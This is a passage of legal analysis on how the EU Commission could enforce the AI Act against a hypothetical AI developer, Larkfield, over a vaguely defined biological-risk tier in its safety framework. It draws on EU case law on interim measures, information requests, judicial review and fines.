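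The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act already lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so an interim measure could be seen as a faster version of an existing power. It could also cite the 1980 *Camera Care* case, in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation at the time didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end breaches would otherwise be ineffective. But it required a hearing and said the measures must be temporary. Article 5(3) mentions neither a hearing nor a time limit.

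The Court narrowed that power in a 1984 case about Ford, ruling that an interim measure can't go beyond what the Commission could order in its final decision. Larkfield could point out that proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine, so they can't justify a temporary ban. The Commission would have to answer that the ban anticipates a request under Article 93.

CCIA Europe's complaint that Article 5(3) gives companies no right to be heard is weaker. Article 94 of the AI Act already gives them that right for any "measure, decision or order", and an implementing regulation can't take it away.

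### What the rulings on platform fees add

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that would hear such a case, annulled Commission decisions over a similar problem in September 2025. Under the DSA, very large platforms pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee based on their average number of monthly users. The Commission set out its method for counting users in annexes to the individual decisions that charged Meta and TikTok for 2023. According to its press release, the court ruled that the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. A delegated act can add to a law on less important points, and the European Parliament and the member states can block it.

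The court didn't object to the method's content and found nothing wrong with making the companies pay. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court also upheld the Commission's right to use a common method. The court therefore left the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could redo them, as Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported.

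The rulings show a risk for Article 5(3), because judges annulled decisions for being based on the wrong kind of act even though the companies did owe the money. The defect in Article 5(3) would also be harder to fix. The DSA allowed the Commission to adopt its method properly in a delegated act, but the AI Act provides for no delegated act on interim measures, so the legislators would have to amend the Act.

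Larkfield probably couldn't challenge Article 5(3) until the Commission used it to issue an order. Larkfield could then ask the court to annul the order on the ground that Article 5(3) is invalid.

The Commission can avoid this risk by relying on Article 93 directly. It would normally have to give Larkfield 10 working days to comment before requesting a restriction, but in an emergency it could act first and hear the company afterwards. The penalties are also clearer under this route, because Article 101 doesn't mention interim measures under the implementing regulation.

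### Which steps can a company take to court?

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul an act that has binding effects on it. The main grounds are that the Commission had no power to adopt the act, broke an important procedural rule or got the law wrong. The company has two months from learning of the decision to apply, plus ten days the court's rules add for distance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that every Commission decision under the AI Act is open to review.

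Most of what the AI Office does isn't a decision in this sense. In a 1981 case about IBM, the Court of Justice held that a company can't challenge the opening of a competition case or the Commission's provisional charges, because these steps only prepare for a later decision. The same reasoning should apply to preliminary findings under the AI Act.

| Step | Can Larkfield challenge it? | Reason |
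|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the framework in informal talks | No | It has no legal effect |
| "Simple request" for information | Unclear | It depends on whether silence can lead to a fine |
| Decision requiring access to a model | Yes | Refusal can lead to a fine |
| Opening of proceedings or preliminary findings | No | They only prepare a decision |
| Interim measures | Yes | They bind Larkfield immediately |
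| Request to restrict a model | Probably | Refusal can lead to a fine |
| Fine | Yes | It is a final decision |

The simple requests that companies received in August 2026 are the hardest case. For AI systems, the 2026 amendments, as they appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text, require a simple request to state that the company doesn't have to reply, and a decision to mention the company's right to go to court. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't distinguish between the two.

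EU courts judge a document by its effect rather than its title. If the Commission can fine Larkfield for ignoring the letter, the letter is binding and Larkfield should be able to challenge it. If Larkfield is free to ignore the letter, the court has nothing to annul, but the Commission could then hardly fine Larkfield for not replying. A company that received a binding request on 24 August had until about 3 November to challenge it. If it waited for a fine, it may have lost the chance to challenge the request itself.

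### How broad a demand for documents can be

The case law on information requests strongly favours the Commission. In *Orkem* (1989), a French chemical company suspected of joining a cartel objected to the Commission's questions. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must provide facts and existing documents even if they help prove it broke the law, but that the Commission can't force a company to give answers that amount to admitting the breach.

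The AI Office could therefore ask Larkfield which test result its staff treated as "significant help", and demand every draft of the tier. It couldn't make Larkfield confirm that it "failed to assess the biological risk". It is less clear whether the Office could ask about motives. In *Orkem*, the Court struck out questions about the purpose of the company's conduct, so the Office should be careful about asking why Larkfield left the tier undefined. It can ask for the minutes of the meeting instead.

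Meta later challenged how much the Commission can demand. In 2020 the Commission ordered it to hand over all documents handled by three managers that contained certain phrases, and threatened to fine it €8 million a day. The search terms included "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023). Meta argued that these terms would mostly produce irrelevant documents.

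In May 2023, the General Court rejected Meta's challenge to a Commission request for documents. Meta had attacked some of the search terms as examples of a general problem. According to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, the court refused to judge the request as a whole because one term may be too vague while another is precise enough. In its appeal, summarised on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Meta also complained that the Commission had asked for documents without the safeguards that apply during inspections.

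In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing Meta's appeals. In his view, the Commission must state what it is investigating and which breach it suspects, but needn't show at that stage that each document is relevant. His opinion isn't binding, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

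If the Court agrees, a request for Larkfield's internal messages about "significant help" should be easy to defend. The phrase is much narrower than "for free" and comes from the framework under investigation. Larkfield would need to object to particular questions, since a general complaint about the burden would probably fail.

### Pausing a decision during the case

Going to court doesn't stop a Commission decision from taking effect. A company can ask the General Court's president to suspend the decision, but must show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The president also weighs the company's interests against the public's.

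Meta won a concession through this procedure. After interim hearings in 2020, the Commission changed its demands and added a virtual data room, which controlled access to documents containing sensitive personal data. Meta kept that protection even though it lost the main case at the General Court.

Larkfield could rarely get a fine suspended, because the Commission can repay money and companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. A ban on selling L1 would be harder to reverse, since customers who move to a competitor may never come back. Google warned of "irreversible harm" in September 2026 when it challenged an EU order to share search data (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). Larkfield would have a reasonable chance of getting a ban suspended if the only problem with L1 were an undefined tier. If tests showed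 that L1 helped novices make weapons, the public interest would almost certainly outweigh Larkfield's lost sales.

### How closely judges examine technical findings

*Tetra Laval* (2005) is the leading case on how the EU courts review the Commission's complex judgments. The Commission had blocked a maker of drinks cartons from buying a maker of equipment for plastic bottles, because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the other market. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but required judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion.

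The case is relevant to AI because it concerned a prediction. If the Commission claimed that Larkfield's vague tier would lead it to release a dangerous model in 2029, judges would want good evidence for each step between the wording and the harm.

In *Microsoft* (2007), the court applied this approach to technical questions, including how much information Microsoft had to give competitors so that their software could work with Windows. The judges wouldn't replace the Commission's technical assessment with their own, and they upheld a fine of €497 million. However, they annulled the Commission's order that Microsoft pay for an outside monitor with independent access to its staff, documents and source code, because the Commission had no legal power to impose one. The court's strictness about the limits of the Commission's authority is another bad sign for Article 5(3).

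The most useful recent case also concerns Meta. In 2023 the Commission designated Meta a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The designation covered services including Facebook, Messenger and Marketplace, Meta's site for buying and selling goods. On 3 June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation for Facebook and Messenger but annulled it for Marketplace (De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*).

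Meta had changed Marketplace at the end of July 2023, shortly before the designation. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and didn't properly analyse the effect of the changes. The Law Society Gazette's *Meta wins Marketplace DMA challenge* (2026) reports that the court called the factors the Commission relied on "hypothetical and incomplete". PwC's *Digital Markets Act* adds that the Commission gave too little reasoning for Meta to understand the designation or for judges to review it.

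The AI Office should expect the same problem, because companies update their frameworks often. If Larkfield defined its tier while the case was under way, the Commission would have to explain whether the new definition fixed the original flaw and, if so, why a fine for the earlier period was still justified.

### Attacking a finding that a framework is too vague

Suppose the Commission fines Larkfield €30 million in May 2028 after deciding that the undefined biological tier prevented Larkfield from properly assessing L1's risks, in breach of Article 55. Larkfield challenges the decision in the General Court on every ground its lawyers can find.

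| Larkfield's argument | How strong is it? |
|---|---|
| Article 55 doesn't require a criterion for "significant help" | Strong, because judges decide what the law means without deferring to the Commission |
| The Commission treated a departure from the Code as a breach of the Act | Very strong if the decision does this |
| The Commission ignored Larkfield's internal threshold or its corrected tier | Very strong if true, after the Marketplace ruling |
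| The decision doesn't explain what was missing from the tier | Very strong if true |
| Larkfield couldn't see an important document | Fairly strong if the document could have helped its defence |
| Other experts would have read the biological tests differently | Weak, unless the Commission ignored important evidence |
| The Commission asked for too many documents | Weak, and probably too late |
| The fine is too high | Uncertain, because judges can change the amount in either direction |

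A decision that calls Larkfield's framework "insufficiently detailed and below the state of the art" would be easy to attack. It doesn't identify the missing detail, the better method or the effect on Larkfield's assessment of L1. The Commission could do much better with reasoning like this:

> Larkfield planned extra safeguards for any model that gives "significant help". In April 2027 it tested L1 on novices. Two qualified evaluators have read the results and disagree about whether L1 gave such help, because Larkfield had never decided which result would count and its internal records contain no other criterion. Its release committee discussed the trial on 28 May without settling the question, so Larkfield released L1 without determining whether it needed the extra safeguards. Larkfield ended this failure when it adopted a threshold in September, but the later threshold doesn't excuse it.

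This reasoning should survive review fairly well. It is based on Larkfield's duty to assess and mitigate risks, and uses the framework as evidence. It also addresses the internal records and the later correction, so Larkfield can't claim that the Commission overlooked them. Judges wouldn't need to decide how dangerous L1 is or how precise every tier must be.

Larkfield's best remaining argument would be the one about Article 55. Its lawyers could say that the committee assessed the risk when it discussed the trial and concluded that L1 was safe enough. Much would then depend on whether the minutes show that the committee weighed the results and gave reasons. If it did, it made an assessment, even if an outsider finds it unconvincing, but it made none if it simply moved on to the launch date.

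Judges have more freedom over the amount of a fine. Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the court agreed that Larkfield had broken the law but thought the Commission had ignored Larkfield's quick correction, it could cut the €30 million to €10 million without sending the case back. This power covers only the fine, so the judges couldn't write a better tier for Larkfield or order it to adopt one.

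A win for Larkfield might not end the matter either. The Commission must fill any gap left by an annulment (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). If the judges objected only to thin reasons or a missing document, the Commission could correct the mistake and fine Larkfield again, since the limitation period would have been paused during the case. If they ruled that Article 55 doesn't require a company to decide in advance what counts as too dangerous, the Commission would lose its main legal argument against every vague framework.

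Either outcome would take years. The Marketplace judgment, which kanzlei.biz's *EuG* reproduces, came a year after the hearing and almost three years after the designation. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Google challenged a 2018 competition fine over Android in both courts. The General Court reduced the fine slightly in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the remaining €4.1 billion in July 2026 (Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*).
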